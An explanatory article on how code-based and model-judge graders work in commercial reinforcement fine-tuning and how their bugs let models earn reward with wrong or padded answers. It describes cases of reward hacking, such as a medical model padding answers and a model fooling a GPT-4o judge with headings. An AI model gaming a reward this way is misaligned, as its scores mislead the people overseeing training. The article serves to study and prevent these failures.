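# Bugs and audits of code-based graders in commercial reinforcement fine-tuning

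## How a customer's code becomes a training reward

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) trains an existing language model further on one kind of task. The model attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Several cloud companies sell RFT as a service. The provider supplies the model, hardware and algorithm, while the customer supplies the tasks and the scoring program, called a grader, reward function or verifier.

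The grader's score is the only information the training algorithm has about what a good answer looks like. If a bug makes the grader reward wrong answers, the service trains the model to give them, and the average reward on the customer's screen rises as it would in a successful run.

RFT needs only a way to score a model's answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning, the more familiar method, trains the model to imitate answers that the customer has written. *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends RFT where several answers are valid, or where the best answer is hard to write in advance but a program can check it. AWS's launch notice, *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025), offers RFT to "everyday developers" who lack deep machine learning expertise, so the person writing a grader may never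 have written one before.

### The training loop

A company might want a model to extract the supplier's name, invoice number, date and amount due from the invoices it receives. If its accounts department has already processed 1,000 invoices by hand, the values it recorded can serve as reference answers.

The company uploads a file with one invoice per line. Each line holds the prompt for the model and extra fields that only the grader reads, which here are the recorded values. The service takes a batch of invoices and has the model answer each one several times. The answers differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. The service runs the grader on each answer, and the grader returns a reward, usually a number between 0 and 1. An answer together with its reward is called a rollout.

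Next, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how probable each next word is. This makes high-scoring rollouts more likely and the others less likely. The updated model then answers the next batch. OpenAI says its version repeats this cycle until the training data run out or the customer stops the job at a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training.

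OpenAI offers RFT only for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Training reinforces the chain of thought along with the answer, so if the grader rewards a wrong answer, the reasoning that led to it also becomes more likely.

### False positives, false negatives and reward hacking

Suppose the company starts with the amount due and writes a simple grader that returns 1 if the recorded amount appears anywhere in the model's answer and 0 otherwise. One invoice shows a subtotal of 1,033.33, tax of 206.67 and a total of 1,240.00. A model that answers "1,240.00" earns 1, as it should.

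A model that lists all three amounts also earns 1, because 1,240.00 is among them. This is a false positive, since the grader rewards an answer that is useless to a payment system, which needs a single figure. If the model answers "1240.00" without the comma, the grader finds no match and returns 0. This is a false negative, because the answer is correct.

If listing every amount earns a reward on every invoice, the model will learn during training to list every amount. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the grader's author did not intend, without doing the task. OpenAI's *Graders*, the company's guide to writing these programs, describes it as a shortcut that earns high scores "without real skill". The model only has to produce such a list once by chance and be rewarded for it. It doesn't need to understand the grader or intend to deceive anyone.

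A grader can produce false positives without causing reward hacking. The flaw in the invoice grader is harmless as long as the model never produces a list. The flaw can also accidentally reward answers that show no pattern. Reward hacking begins when the model's behavior shifts towards whatever the flaw rewards.

If the company extends its grader to all four fields and averages the results, an answer with the right supplier, number and date but the wrong amount scores 0.75, although nobody could safely pay the invoice from it. OpenAI recommends gradual scores of this kind because they give the algorithm more to learn from than a bare pass or fail. That seems right for learning speed, but it means the grader rewards some wrong answers by design, and the customer has to decide how many points to deduct for a wrong amount. For training, the absolute score matters less than whether an answer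 scores higher than the model's other answers to the same invoice.

### One update, worked through

The reason lies in the algorithm, which for Amazon Bedrock is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024. OpenAI mentions only "policy-gradient updates" in its guide, the broader family that includes GRPO, so the figures below illustrate the mechanism but may not match what every service computes.

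GRPO treats the rollouts of one task as a group. For each rollout *i* with reward *r*ᵢ it computes an advantage:

advantage of *i* = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size determines how hard the update pushes.

Suppose the model answers one difficult invoice eight times and gets it wrong every time. Seven answers earn 0, but the eighth, which lists every amount on the page, earns 1. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.33. The false positive therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, about +2.65, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.33, about −0.38. The update pushes the model towards listing every amount seven times as hard as it pushes against any one of the other answers.

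(Some implementations compute the standard deviation with seven in the denominator instead of eight, which gives +2.47 and −0.35. Some later variants of GRPO skip the division altogether and use +0.875 and −0.125. The ratio of seven to one is the same in each case.)

For rewards of 0 and 1 there is a general formula. If a fraction *p* of the group earns the reward, each rewarded rollout gets an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and each unrewarded one gets −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With eight rollouts this gives:

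| Rollouts rewarded, out of eight | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

So the rarer a success is within its group, the more it counts. This is sensible when the grader is right, since the model should learn from a lone correct answer to a hard task, but it also gives extra weight to a lone false positive. On a hard invoice, that false positive counts 2.65 times as much as a correct answer on an invoice that the model gets right half the time.

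In the first and last rows, all eight rollouts earn the same reward, so none differs from the group average and the group contributes nothing to the update. Suppose a batch has 32 hard invoices with eight rollouts each, 256 in all. The model fails every one, but the grader wrongly rewards a single rollout on each of two invoices. The other thirty groups contribute nothing, so the whole update comes from the two groups with a false positive, even though fewer than 1% of the rollouts were graded wrongly. A rare bug can dominate an update in this way, most likely on tasks that are too hard for the model.

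AWS's advice to Bedrock customers fits this arithmetic. If rewards are consistently zero before training, AWS recommends supervised fine-tuning first, and if they are above 95 percent, it suggests that RFT may be unnecessary. In both cases, most groups would have no differences in reward to compare. A customer who starts RFT from near zero anyway also risks rewarding wrong answers, because the first rewards to appear may well be false positives.

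False negatives work the same way in reverse. When seven of eight answers to an easy invoice earn the reward and the grader rejects the eighth over a missing comma, that correct answer gets −2.65. The model learns to write the comma, which does little harm. But a grader that rejected an unusual and better method would train the model not to use it.

### Random errors and repeatable ones

RFT tolerates some kinds of grader error quite well. If the invoice grader gives the opposite verdict at random in 10 percent of cases, regardless of what the answer says, a wrong answer earns 0.1 on average and a right one 0.9. Individual updates will sometimes push the model the wrong way. But a wrong answer that was rewarded once will probably earn nothing the next time it comes up, and later updates undo most of the earlier one's effect, so the noise mainly slows training.

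More rollouts don't correct a bug that accepts the same wrong answer every time. Suppose the grader accepts a response that lists every amount on an invoice, as long as the right one is included. That response always earns 1, the same as a correct answer. If the model picks out the right amount on only 70 percent of invoices, its ordinary attempts earn 0.7 on average. The algorithm will then favor listing every amount over picking out the right one, which is the skill the company wanted.

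The effect also compounds, because the more often the model produces a list, the more chances the algorithm has to reward one. If the model produces a list in 1 percent of its answers, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8 percent. Once training has raised the rate to 5 percent, about a third of the groups contain one, and at 20 percent more than four in five do. Most implementations of GRPO limit how far a single update can move the model, and many add a penalty for drifting far from the original. These measures slow the process but don't help the algorithm distinguish false positives from real successes.

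Random and repeatable errors are harder to tell apart in practice than in these two cases. Some customers use a model judge, a second language model that reads the answer and assigns a score. Its errors can look random from one answer to the next and still depend on something in the text, such as length or a confident tone. Because training can reinforce any such feature that raises the score, it matters more whether the errors are independent of what the model writes than whether they look random.

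### Why a grader is not an ordinary test

A grader often looks like a test that a programmer would write to check software, and customers may reasonably reuse tests they already have. But the two are used under different conditions. A programmer who writes an invoice reader is trying to make it work. If the test overlooks some kind of error, the program probably won't contain that error, because nothing steered the program towards it. A test for ordinary software is therefore good enough if it catches the usual mistakes.

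With 1,000 invoices and eight rollouts each, the service calls the grader 8,000 times in one pass through the data. A type of answer that the model gives once in a thousand attempts will appear about eight times. Each time it earns a reward, the model becomes a little more likely to give it again. Training thus reinforces whatever the grader rewards, including wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. A grader can judge every answer from the untrained model correctly and still fail later, because the answers change during training.

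Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* tells customers to compare the average reward on the training tasks with that on a separate validation set, and to treat a large divergence as a sign of possible reward hacking. This comparison can miss reward hacking because the same grader scores both sets. A model that earned full marks by listing every amount on an invoice would also earn them on new invoices, so both averages would rise together. OpenAI suggests comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts, which would expose the problem immediately but takes people's time.

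### Which services accept a customer's grader

OpenAI, whose grader format Microsoft also uses, is leaving the fine-tuning market. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one. On July 2, it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

RFT at OpenAI may have ended in practice about ten weeks before the official last day for new jobs. OpenAI's guide lists only one model for it, o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of planned retirements, set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. While the service was open, customers could combine text comparisons, model judges and their own Python code to grade outputs. OpenAI ran the Python code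 on its own machines without network access.

Microsoft Foundry, the AI platform in Microsoft's Azure cloud, still uses that design. Its customers can choose text comparisons, a model judge, a Python function or a weighted combination. Microsoft runs the Python code in a closed environment with no network access, 2 GB of memory and a limit of two minutes per run. With a newer option, still in private preview in June 2026, Foundry calls a web address instead, so customers can write the grader in any language and run it on a server they choose. In April, Microsoft added three versions of the GPT-4.1 model as judges and a guide to designing graders, according to an update on its fine-tuning service (Microsoft, 2026).

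Access to RFT on Foundry is also narrowing, at least for new customers. According to Microsoft's retirement schedule as of June 2026, o4-mini retires there on October 16, 2026. After that, only existing customers can train it, until at least April 16, 2027. Microsoft moved RFT for GPT-5, the other model on offer, out of preview in May 2026 but kept it invitation-only.

Amazon Bedrock, a managed service for language models, introduced reinforcement fine-tuning in December 2025 with a single model, Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026) announced in February that the service would also cover models from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and Alibaba's Qwen family, whose weights anyone can download, and would accept requests in OpenAI's format. Customers can use a model judge or write a code grader, which sits in their own account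 and runs on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand.

Amazon also sells RFT through SageMaker AI, its platform for training models. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company extended the service to 12 more open-weight models, the largest of which is gpt-oss-120b. In June it added training for agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (2026) describes a service that manages the whole training loop and charges by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. A rollout here is the agent's full sequence of steps, so a grader has much more to check than the four fields of an invoice.

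Smaller companies also offer RFT, but they divide the work with customers differently. Fireworks AI, which began selling it in 2025, has customers write an evaluator in Python and, in the simplest arrangement, runs it on Fireworks' machines. Prime Intellect opened a public hub in August 2025 where people share tasks and graders bundled as Python packages, so a customer can train on a grader written by a stranger. Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, leaves the training loop to the customer. The customer's program requests rollouts from Tinker, scores them on the customer's computer and sends back the numbers for the update. Thinking Machines therefore doesn't need to receive the grader's code, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft hold the full source of every Python grader they run.

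## OpenAI's Python graders and the bugs they let through

The code that OpenAI receives from a customer can be only a few lines long. A Python grader must contain a function named `grade`, which takes two arguments and returns a number. The flawed invoice grader described earlier would look like this:

```python
def grade(sample, item):
    if item["amount"] in sample["output_text"]:
        return 1.0
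    return 0.0
```

Here `sample` holds the model's answer, and `item` holds the matching line of training data, including the recorded amount. The answer is stored as plain text in `output_text`. If the customer has set a response format, which makes the model fill in named fields, the grader can read individual fields from `output_json`.

Like Microsoft, OpenAI gives the function no network access and limits each run to two minutes and 2 GB of memory. It also allows 1 GB of disk space and two processor cores. The code can import 16 libraries that OpenAI has installed, including tools for algebra, database queries and molecules. A grader can parse a database query, but without network access it can't run the query on the customer's own database or call another model to judge an answer. Customers who want such checks have to substitute related ones that work within these limits.

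Many tasks don't need Python at all, because OpenAI also offers ready-made graders and a way to combine them:

| Type | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| String check | Tests whether the answer equals the reference, differs from it or contains it | 0 or 1 |
| Text similarity | Measures how much wording the answer shares with the reference | 0 to 1 |
| Score model | Sends the answer and the customer's instructions to an OpenAI model, which returns a score | A range that the customer sets |
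| Python | Runs the customer's function | The number that the function returns |
| Combined | Puts the scores of several graders into a formula | The result of the formula |

Formulas can use ordinary arithmetic and functions such as `min` and `max`.

### What validation establishes

Before training, a customer can test a grader with two API endpoints. `validate` checks the grader's definition, and `run` applies the grader to one answer that the customer supplies. According to OpenAI's *Alpha*, the reference page for both, a successful `validate` call returns only the grader itself. A `run` call returns the reward, the score from each part of a combined grader, and a list of error flags. One flag marks a crash in the Python code, and others mark an answer that the service couldn't parse or a model judge that refused to give a score.

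These calls can show that the service accepts the grader and that the code runs on the answers the customer tried, but not that a higher score means a better answer, because neither endpoint has any information about the task beyond what the customer sent. For example, OpenAI's guide includes a template whose only working line is `return 1.0`. This code is valid and runs without error, but it gives every answer full marks.

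### Crashes and missing fields

If a Python grader crashes or returns something other than a valid number, OpenAI records a reward of 0. Training continues, and the model's answer counts the same as a wrong one.

Suppose a mathematics grader converts the answer to a number with Python's `float` function and accepts anything within 0.001 of the reference. If the correct answer is one third, "0.3333" scores 1, but "1/3" scores 0 because `float` raises an error on it, even though it is more exact. Training then makes the model less likely to answer with fractions. The customer probably didn't test a fraction before training, since graders tend to crash on answers their authors didn't expect.

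A crash could also produce a false positive if the grader that crashes is meant to deduct points. Suppose a company trains a model to write customer emails and uses the formula `quality - leak`, where `leak` is a Python grader that returns 1 if the email reveals account details. If `leak` crashes on an oddly formatted email and its 0 goes into the formula, nothing is deducted, even if the email reveals account details. The model could then learn to write emails in the format that causes the crash.

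The `run` endpoint would flag this kind of crash, but only if the customer submitted an answer that triggered it. During training, customers see error counts and rates for each grader. By contrast, *RL fine tuning* from Runloop, a company that rents out isolated machines for coding agents, describes a service that returns a reason for each failed rollout. Customers can then drop timeouts and installation errors from the training data instead of scoring them as wrong answers.

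Microsoft, which uses the same grader format, advises customers to handle every possible error in their code and always return a number, because too many exceptions will make the job fail. Following this advice can hide the bug. If the customer wraps the whole function in a handler that returns 0 for any error, the mathematics grader still rejects "1/3", and the service no longer has an exception to count. It would be safer to handle only expected errors and let the others show up in the error rate.

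A wrong field name can also go unnoticed. In its April update, Microsoft gives the example of a grader that looks for a field called `capital` in data that uses `reference_answer`, and warns that such a job will "fail silently or score incorrectly". The invoice grader above would crash on a missing field, which would at least raise the error rate. To avoid the crash, a programmer might write `item.get("amount", "")`, which substitutes an empty string when the field is missing. Python treats an empty string as part of every string, so every answer to that invoice would earn 1.

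If the field is missing from the whole file, the average reward is a perfect 1.0, which should make anyone suspicious. The bug is harder to notice when the field is missing from only a fifth of the lines, because the average is then just higher than it should be. The model learns nothing from the lines that lack the field.

### Text checks

The string check has an operation called `like`, which returns 1 if the answer contains the reference. OpenAI suggests string checks for simple pass-or-fail answers, including those that contain the right information. A model can satisfy `like` by naming every candidate, as in the example of the invoice that lists every amount. If a question has three possible labels, "yes", "no" and "needs review", an answer that includes all three always scores 1.

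A wrong answer can pass even if the model doesn't list anything. "No" occurs in "not" and "know", so "I do not know" passes whenever the reference is "no". An invoice total of 240.00 occurs inside 1,240.00, so a model that overstates the bill by a thousand gets full credit.

Requiring an exact match with the `eq` operation removes these false positives but can create false negatives. One of Microsoft's examples is a puzzle in which the model has to place arithmetic signs between the digits 1 to 9 so that the result is 100. The data file stores one solution:

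1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 × 9 = 100

But 1 × 2 × 3 − 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 9 is also 100. An exact comparison with the stored solution would give this second answer 0, and would also give the first one 0 if the model left out the spaces. A Python grader could do the arithmetic instead, but it would also have to check that the answer uses all nine digits in order, since otherwise "100 = 100" would pass.

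Text similarity gives partial credit for answers close to the reference, but it measures only how close the spelling is. OpenAI's guide demonstrates Python graders with a function from RapidFuzz, a text-comparison library. In the guide's example, the reference answer is "fuzzy wuzzy had no hair", and the model's answer is "fuzzy wuzzy was a bear".

RapidFuzz bases its basic ratio on the number of characters one would have to delete and insert to turn one text into the other. This works out as:

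similarity = 2 × *M* / (length of first text + length of second text)

*M* is the largest number of characters that appear in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. The two sentences share "fuzzy wuzzy" and the space after it, which makes 12 characters. In the remainder, "was a bear" and "had no hair" share an *a*, two spaces, another *a* and an *r*, which makes five more. The sentences are 22 and 23 characters long, so the similarity is 2 × 17 / 45, or about 0.76. (The function in OpenAI's example, `WRatio`, takes the highest of several weighted comparisons. Here the basic ratio is the highest, so the result is the same.)

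In the reference, Fuzzy Wuzzy was hairless, and in the answer he was a bear, yet the answer gets three quarters of full marks. Its score relative to better answers matters more for training. "Fuzzy wuzzy was bald" has the right meaning but scores about 0.71, so if both answers appeared in the same group, training would favor the wrong one.

OpenAI presumably chose the nursery rhyme only to show the function call, but some of the library's other functions are even more lenient. `token_set_ratio` compares the words in two texts and returns the maximum score if all the words in one appear in the other, even if the other has extra words. With the reference "the company is compliant", the answer "the company is not compliant" would get the maximum score.

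### Rewards for guessing

A different problem with combined graders is that a model can earn points on the easy part of a task and ignore the rest. In OpenAI's main example for RFT, a model answers questions about the security practices of a fictional company called Copernicus. It gives a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation based on the company's policy document. A string check scores the label, a model judge scores the explanation, and the formula `0.5 * compliant + 0.5 * explanation` averages the two scores.

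The example has three training questions, and the right label for two of them is "yes". A model that always says "yes" without reading the policy gets half marks on those two and averages 0.33 across all three. A model that guesses "yes" two thirds of the time and "needs review" one third of the time picks the right label in five cases out of nine and averages 0.28. So a model that can't tell the cases apart scores best by always giving the most common label, and training will push it to do that.

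OpenAI notes that these few lines are only an illustration and that real data should be more varied. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, a page of examples and advice, recommends balancing the labels or giving rare ones more weight, and changing a task's format if the model can succeed by luck. Multiplying the two scores instead of averaging them could also help, because an answer would then need both the right label and a decent explanation to score above 0. However, few answers might manage that early in training.

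The judge's instructions in the same example also contain a contradiction. An answer that invents policy details is supposed to score 0, but one of the worked examples gives 0.5 to "Yes, Copernicus encrypts data in transit and at rest", with a note that it assumes something without confirmation. The Copernicus policy doesn't mention encryption in transit, so a judge that follows the example will give half marks to an invented security claim. Even with the wrong label, the whole answer would earn 0.25, more than an honest but badly worded answer that scores 0.

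### What customers see during training

OpenAI reports errors separately for each grader, on the training tasks and on the validation tasks. It distinguishes between answers it can't parse, references to fields that don't exist, crashes in the customer's code, and failures of OpenAI's own machines. OpenAI tries not to stop a job over such errors. If there are enough Python crashes, the job fails and the customer sees some of the error messages. If there are fewer, the customer has to notice the error rate on the dashboard.

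None of these figures counts false positives, because the grader runs normally when it rewards a wrong answer. OpenAI's guide reproduces the metrics from a real job at step 10 of 20. The average reward was 0.42 in training and 0.68 in validation, and every grader error rate was zero. The zeros mean that the judge returned a usable score each time. They don't show whether the validation answers deserved 0.68. That average is also less precise than it looks, because the token counts imply that the judge scored about 500 training answers at that step but only 20 validation answers.

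The same scores determine which checkpoints are kept. OpenAI saves a checkpoint at each validation step and keeps the three with the highest average validation reward. Suppose the average climbs slowly to 0.61 as the model gets better at the task. The model then learns to exploit a loophole in the grader, and the average rises to 0.83, 0.90 and 0.94 over the next three validation steps. OpenAI keeps those three checkpoints and discards the best one from before the model learned the exploit.

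A customer who notices in time can prevent this by pausing the job, which creates a snapshot. OpenAI also stores the prompts, answers and scores from every validation step, so the customer can later find when the answers changed, even if the model from that point is gone. For combined graders, the dashboard shows a separate curve for each part. In the Copernicus example, a rising label score with a flat explanation score would suggest that the model is guessing. OpenAI also screens trained models for harmful content, but that screening would not catch a wrong invoice total.

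OpenAI's advice to compare the grader's scores with experts' ratings applies before training as well. If experts agree on how to rank three answers, the grader's scores should put them in the same order. But the comparison has to cover the kinds of answer the model will give later, and experts can only rate the answers they are given.

### Checking code without running it

Runloop's work on code for Stripe, a payments company, shows how a grader can measure something useful and still leave out most of the task. Programmers connect their software to Stripe through its programming interface, but language models writing this code often invent functions or use outdated ones. *Training an Expert Coding Agent with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Sandler, Favero and Tejankar, 2025) describes how Runloop trained Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, to do better, using only ten prompts and Predibase's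 training service rather than OpenAI's.

They scored answers with two graders. One checked the format, such as whether the answer had labeled code blocks and file names. The other used AST-grep, a tool that searches a program's syntax tree (the code parsed into its parts), to find particular Stripe calls and check their parameters against Stripe's integration guides. Neither grader ran the code. The share of answers that passed the syntax-tree check rose from 33 to 71 percent, more than twice the rate of OpenAI's o4-mini.

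This probably reflects some real learning, because the model has to name calls that exist and give them the right parameters to pass the check. But code can contain a correct call and still not work. The call might sit in a function that the rest of the program never uses, or charge the wrong customer. The 71 percent comes from the same check that supplied the reward, so it doesn't measure how often this happened. Sandler and colleagues acknowledge that the check doesn't prove the code correct, and describe it as a signal of the direction of improvement.

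They also tried stricter grading by adding linting, which searches code for likely mistakes, and type checking, which tests whether each value is of the right kind, but training became unstable. It recovered when they went back to the two simple graders, then became unstable again when they introduced the harder checks gradually. They attribute the instability to the base model too rarely writing code that passed.

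That is consistent with how GRPO works on tasks that are too hard for the model, if Predibase's algorithm works similarly. A stricter grader leaves fewer ways to earn a reward without doing the task, but a model that can't yet do the task may learn nothing from it. Sandler and colleagues suggest deducting points according to how serious each mistake is. That would restore some variation in the scores, but it would also create more partial scores that the model could earn without solving the problem.

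Runloop built graders of the same kind for OpenAI's service. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise’s own version of OpenAI’s o4-mini* reports a 12 percent improvement on Stripe code, again with checks on the syntax tree. AST-grep's Python library is one of the 16 that OpenAI installs. A call to Stripe's own test system would be a more convincing test, but a Python grader without network access can't make one.

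### A judge that rewarded padding

When a correct answer can take many forms, customers can have a language model score the answers. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a worked example with code, presents three graders for one medical task, the second of which failed.

The task was to read a short description of a patient and name the most likely outcome. OpenAI trained o4-mini on 100 such cases and kept another 100 for testing. It prompted the model to reply with exactly one phrase.

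The first grader compared texts, giving 85 percent of the weight to `token_set_ratio`, the lenient function described above, and 15 percent to an exact match. Before training, o4-mini averaged between 0.57 and 0.59 on the training cases. The guide's code labels this average "accuracy", but in the first run only 16 of the 100 answers matched the reference exactly. The rest of the score came from partial credit, some of it for wrong answers. For example, "hypopituitarism" scored 0.48 when the reference was "pituitary adenoma", because the words share many letters.

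This grader would have given 0.85 to an answer that contained every word of the reference plus a page of other text. The reward stayed flat during training, so the model didn't exploit this flaw, or at least not enough to matter. OpenAI concluded that the scores didn't give the model enough information about which answers were better, and replaced the grader with a judge.

The judge was GPT-4.1, with a list of criteria that added or subtracted points:

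| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Exact match | +0.15 |
| Clinical synonym | +0.35 |
| Same family of diseases | +0.35 |
| Some words in common | +0.15 |
| Completely unrelated | −0.10 |

During training the scores rose quickly, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points. The model had begun to pad its answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. Where the reference answer was "aspirin", the model's answer was an immediate 325 mg chewable tablet plus nitroglycerin. OpenAI reports that the higher scores didn't reflect better clinical accuracy. OpenAI doesn't say what first raised suspicion, but its guide presents the jump in scores and the text of the answers as evidence, and anyone who read a few answers would have seen the problem.

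Two features of the design help to explain it. The judge received the reference and the model's answer, but not the instruction to reply with one phrase, so it had no basis for penalizing a long answer. Read literally, the criteria also give a longer answer that includes a synonym a higher score than the reference answer alone. The reference answer earns 0.65 for an exact match, the right family and common words. The longer answer loses the 0.15 for an exact match but gains 0.35, for a total of 0.85. GPT-4.1 may not have applied the criteria so literally, but nothing in them favors the short answer that OpenAI wanted.

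OpenAI had tested this judge before training. It used o3, another of its models, to check whether the judge scored better answers higher, and revised the instructions until the results agreed. The test used answers from the untrained model, which hadn't yet learned to pad, so the judge's flaw didn't matter until training had changed the answers.

For the third grader, OpenAI rewrote the instructions. The new grader first assigns the answer one of six levels, ranging from the same concept to unrelated. That level determines 90 percent of the score, and similarity of wording determines the rest. OpenAI also added examples of good and bad answers and tested the new grader on the padded answers from the failed run.

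On the test cases, the new judge gave the original o4-mini an average score of about 0.67 over three runs and the trained one about 0.72. This gain is smaller than the earlier false one, and not entirely certain. The guide also shows how the scores were distributed in one run of each model, where 46 of the original model's answers scored in the top fifth of the range, compared with 39 of the trained model's. An average estimated from those distributions would be slightly lower after training, and the guide doesn't explain why this conflicts with the averages it reports.

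Some padding also remained. One answer gave the correct "acute rheumatic fever", then named the infection that caused it and the type of immune reaction, and still earned 0.85. OpenAI says review by medical experts is essential in real use. No physician rated the answers in this example, so it is unclear whether the trained model was better at medicine or only at scoring well on the third grader.

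### A judge that preferred headings

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, April 2026) describes a similar failure that came up by accident during a project on teaching models when to decline a question. Jinyan Su trained four models with four mixtures of rewards each to compare the mixtures. The training used GRPO and ran on Su's own setup rather than OpenAI's service. In 12 of the 16 runs, part of the reward came from GPT-4o, which judged answers to HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. The judge saw the reference answer and followed long instructions that OpenAI had written for a different test, SimpleQA.

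In one of the 16 runs, Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, was trained only on HotpotQA and stayed near its starting level for about 400 steps. Within the next few hundred steps, its HotpotQA score jumped and its score on SimpleQA, which was not in the training data, rose from about 5 percent to about 95 percent. Because the same judge scored both datasets, the SimpleQA gain was weaker evidence of general learning than a gain on unseen data would normally be. Su became suspicious because the change was so abrupt and none of the other 15 runs showed anything like it, a comparison that a customer who pays for a single run can't make.

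Su then checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge accepted 31.3 percent of the answers, but only 6.7 percent contained the reference, down from 8.0 percent before training. The post doesn't explain why the judge's figure is so far below the 95 percent on the training curve. The text search worked as a check because the model had never trained against it, though it would make a poor grader for the reasons given above.

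The model had learned a style. Its answers had headings, bold text, bullet points and sections titled "Key context", often with made-up content. On HotpotQA, 59 percent of the answers contained a third-level heading, compared with at most 22 percent in any other run. Su had the judge score the same answers five times, and it gave the same verdict each time on at least 95 percent of them, so the errors were repeatable rather than random.

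To test whether the formatting was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullets to several models' answers without changing their content, and then judged them again. The untrained Qwen3-4B's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3 to 17.3 percent. The model that had learned the style lost 4 points on HotpotQA but gained 10 on SimpleQA when GPT-4o replaced its formatting. That model lost a little on both when a stronger model did the reformatting.

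The pattern supports Su's explanation, though a model that rewrites an answer may also correct it. Su doesn't report how many of the rewritten answers contained the reference.

Su replaced the judge's instructions with a five-line prompt to check only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and made the judge's output as predictable as possible. OpenAI had instead lengthened its instructions in the medical example. Su has trained many more models since and has seen no further reward hacking. That is encouraging, but the original judge also went unexploited in 11 of its 12 runs. Like the original, the new judge scores both the training and the evaluation.

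## Amazon Bedrock, where the grader runs in the customer's own account

On Amazon Bedrock, the grader is a Lambda function in the customer's own cloud account, so, unlike OpenAI's sandboxed code, it can query a real database or call another model to judge a response.

In AWS's March 2026 walkthrough, *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-Compatible APIs*, the customer uploads the training file, deploys the grading function, and starts the job with a single call that names the model, the file and the function's address. Bedrock then runs the training loop, sending the model's answers to the function in batches and using the returned scores for each GRPO update.

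According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*, the function receives a list of answers. Each entry has an `id`, the conversation so far, and a `metadata` field with the reference answer and anything else the customer stored for that prompt. The function returns a list with the same ids. For the invoice task, one entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "123",
  "aggregate_reward_score": 0.75,
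  "metrics_list": [
    {"name": "fields_correct", "value": 0.75, "type": "Reward"},
    {"name": "answer_length", "value": 212, "type": "Metric"}
  ]
}
```

The optional `metrics_list` reports parts of the score (`Reward`) and figures kept only for information (`Metric`). The customer's code works out the total.

Lambda stops a function after 3 seconds unless the customer raises the limit, which can go up to 15 minutes. Bedrock manages the number of simultaneous calls. On SageMaker AI the customer sets it, and the defaults are 64 answers per call and 12 calls at once, according to AWS's *How to build effective reward functions with AWS Lambda* (2026). Lambda also limits how many functions an account can run at once in a region, so a training job can compete with the customer's other software for that capacity.

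### When the function fails

If a call to the grader times out or crashes, Bedrock retries it, waiting longer each time. After three failed retries, the customer gets an error message that identifies the problem. This is stricter than OpenAI's practice of recording a score of 0 and continuing.

However, a crash can do more damage here, because an unhandled error on one answer loses the scores for the whole batch. This gives programmers a reason to catch every error, and AWS's sample code does. It returns 0 if it can't parse an answer or if a temporary fault persists through three attempts, which hides the failure, as on Microsoft's service.

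AWS's *Reinforcement fine-tuning with LLM-as-a-judge*, from April 2026, suggests returning a "neutral" 0.5 on errors instead, so that one failure doesn't stop a training step. But GRPO compares each answer with its group, so no fixed reward is neutral. Suppose seven answers to a hard invoice are wrong and get 0, and the judge times out on the eighth, which gets 0.5. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.165, so the eighth answer's advantage is +2.65, the same as it would be for a full reward of 1. If very long answers cause the timeouts, the model will learn to write them.

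A score of 0 has the opposite problem when the other seven answers are correct. The only neutral value is the average score of the other answers in the group. The function can't compute that average unless all the answers arrive in the same call, so letting the call fail is usually safer.

### Templates and model judges

Bedrock launched RFT with seven grader templates, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning*. AWS's manual for Nova lists three for code: a mathematics checker, a format checker and a blank template. The other four are instructions for model judges, covering instruction following, summarization, reasoning, and faithfulness to source documents. Nova customers can set up a judge in the console, and Bedrock converts their settings into a Lambda function. For gpt-oss and Qwen models, customers call the judge from their own function, according to AWS's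 *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models*.

AWS's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) with Amazon Nova models* recommends checking that a judge agrees with human raters at least as often as the raters agree with each other. This is a sensible test of the judge's scores, but it won't reveal anything the judge wasn't asked to score.

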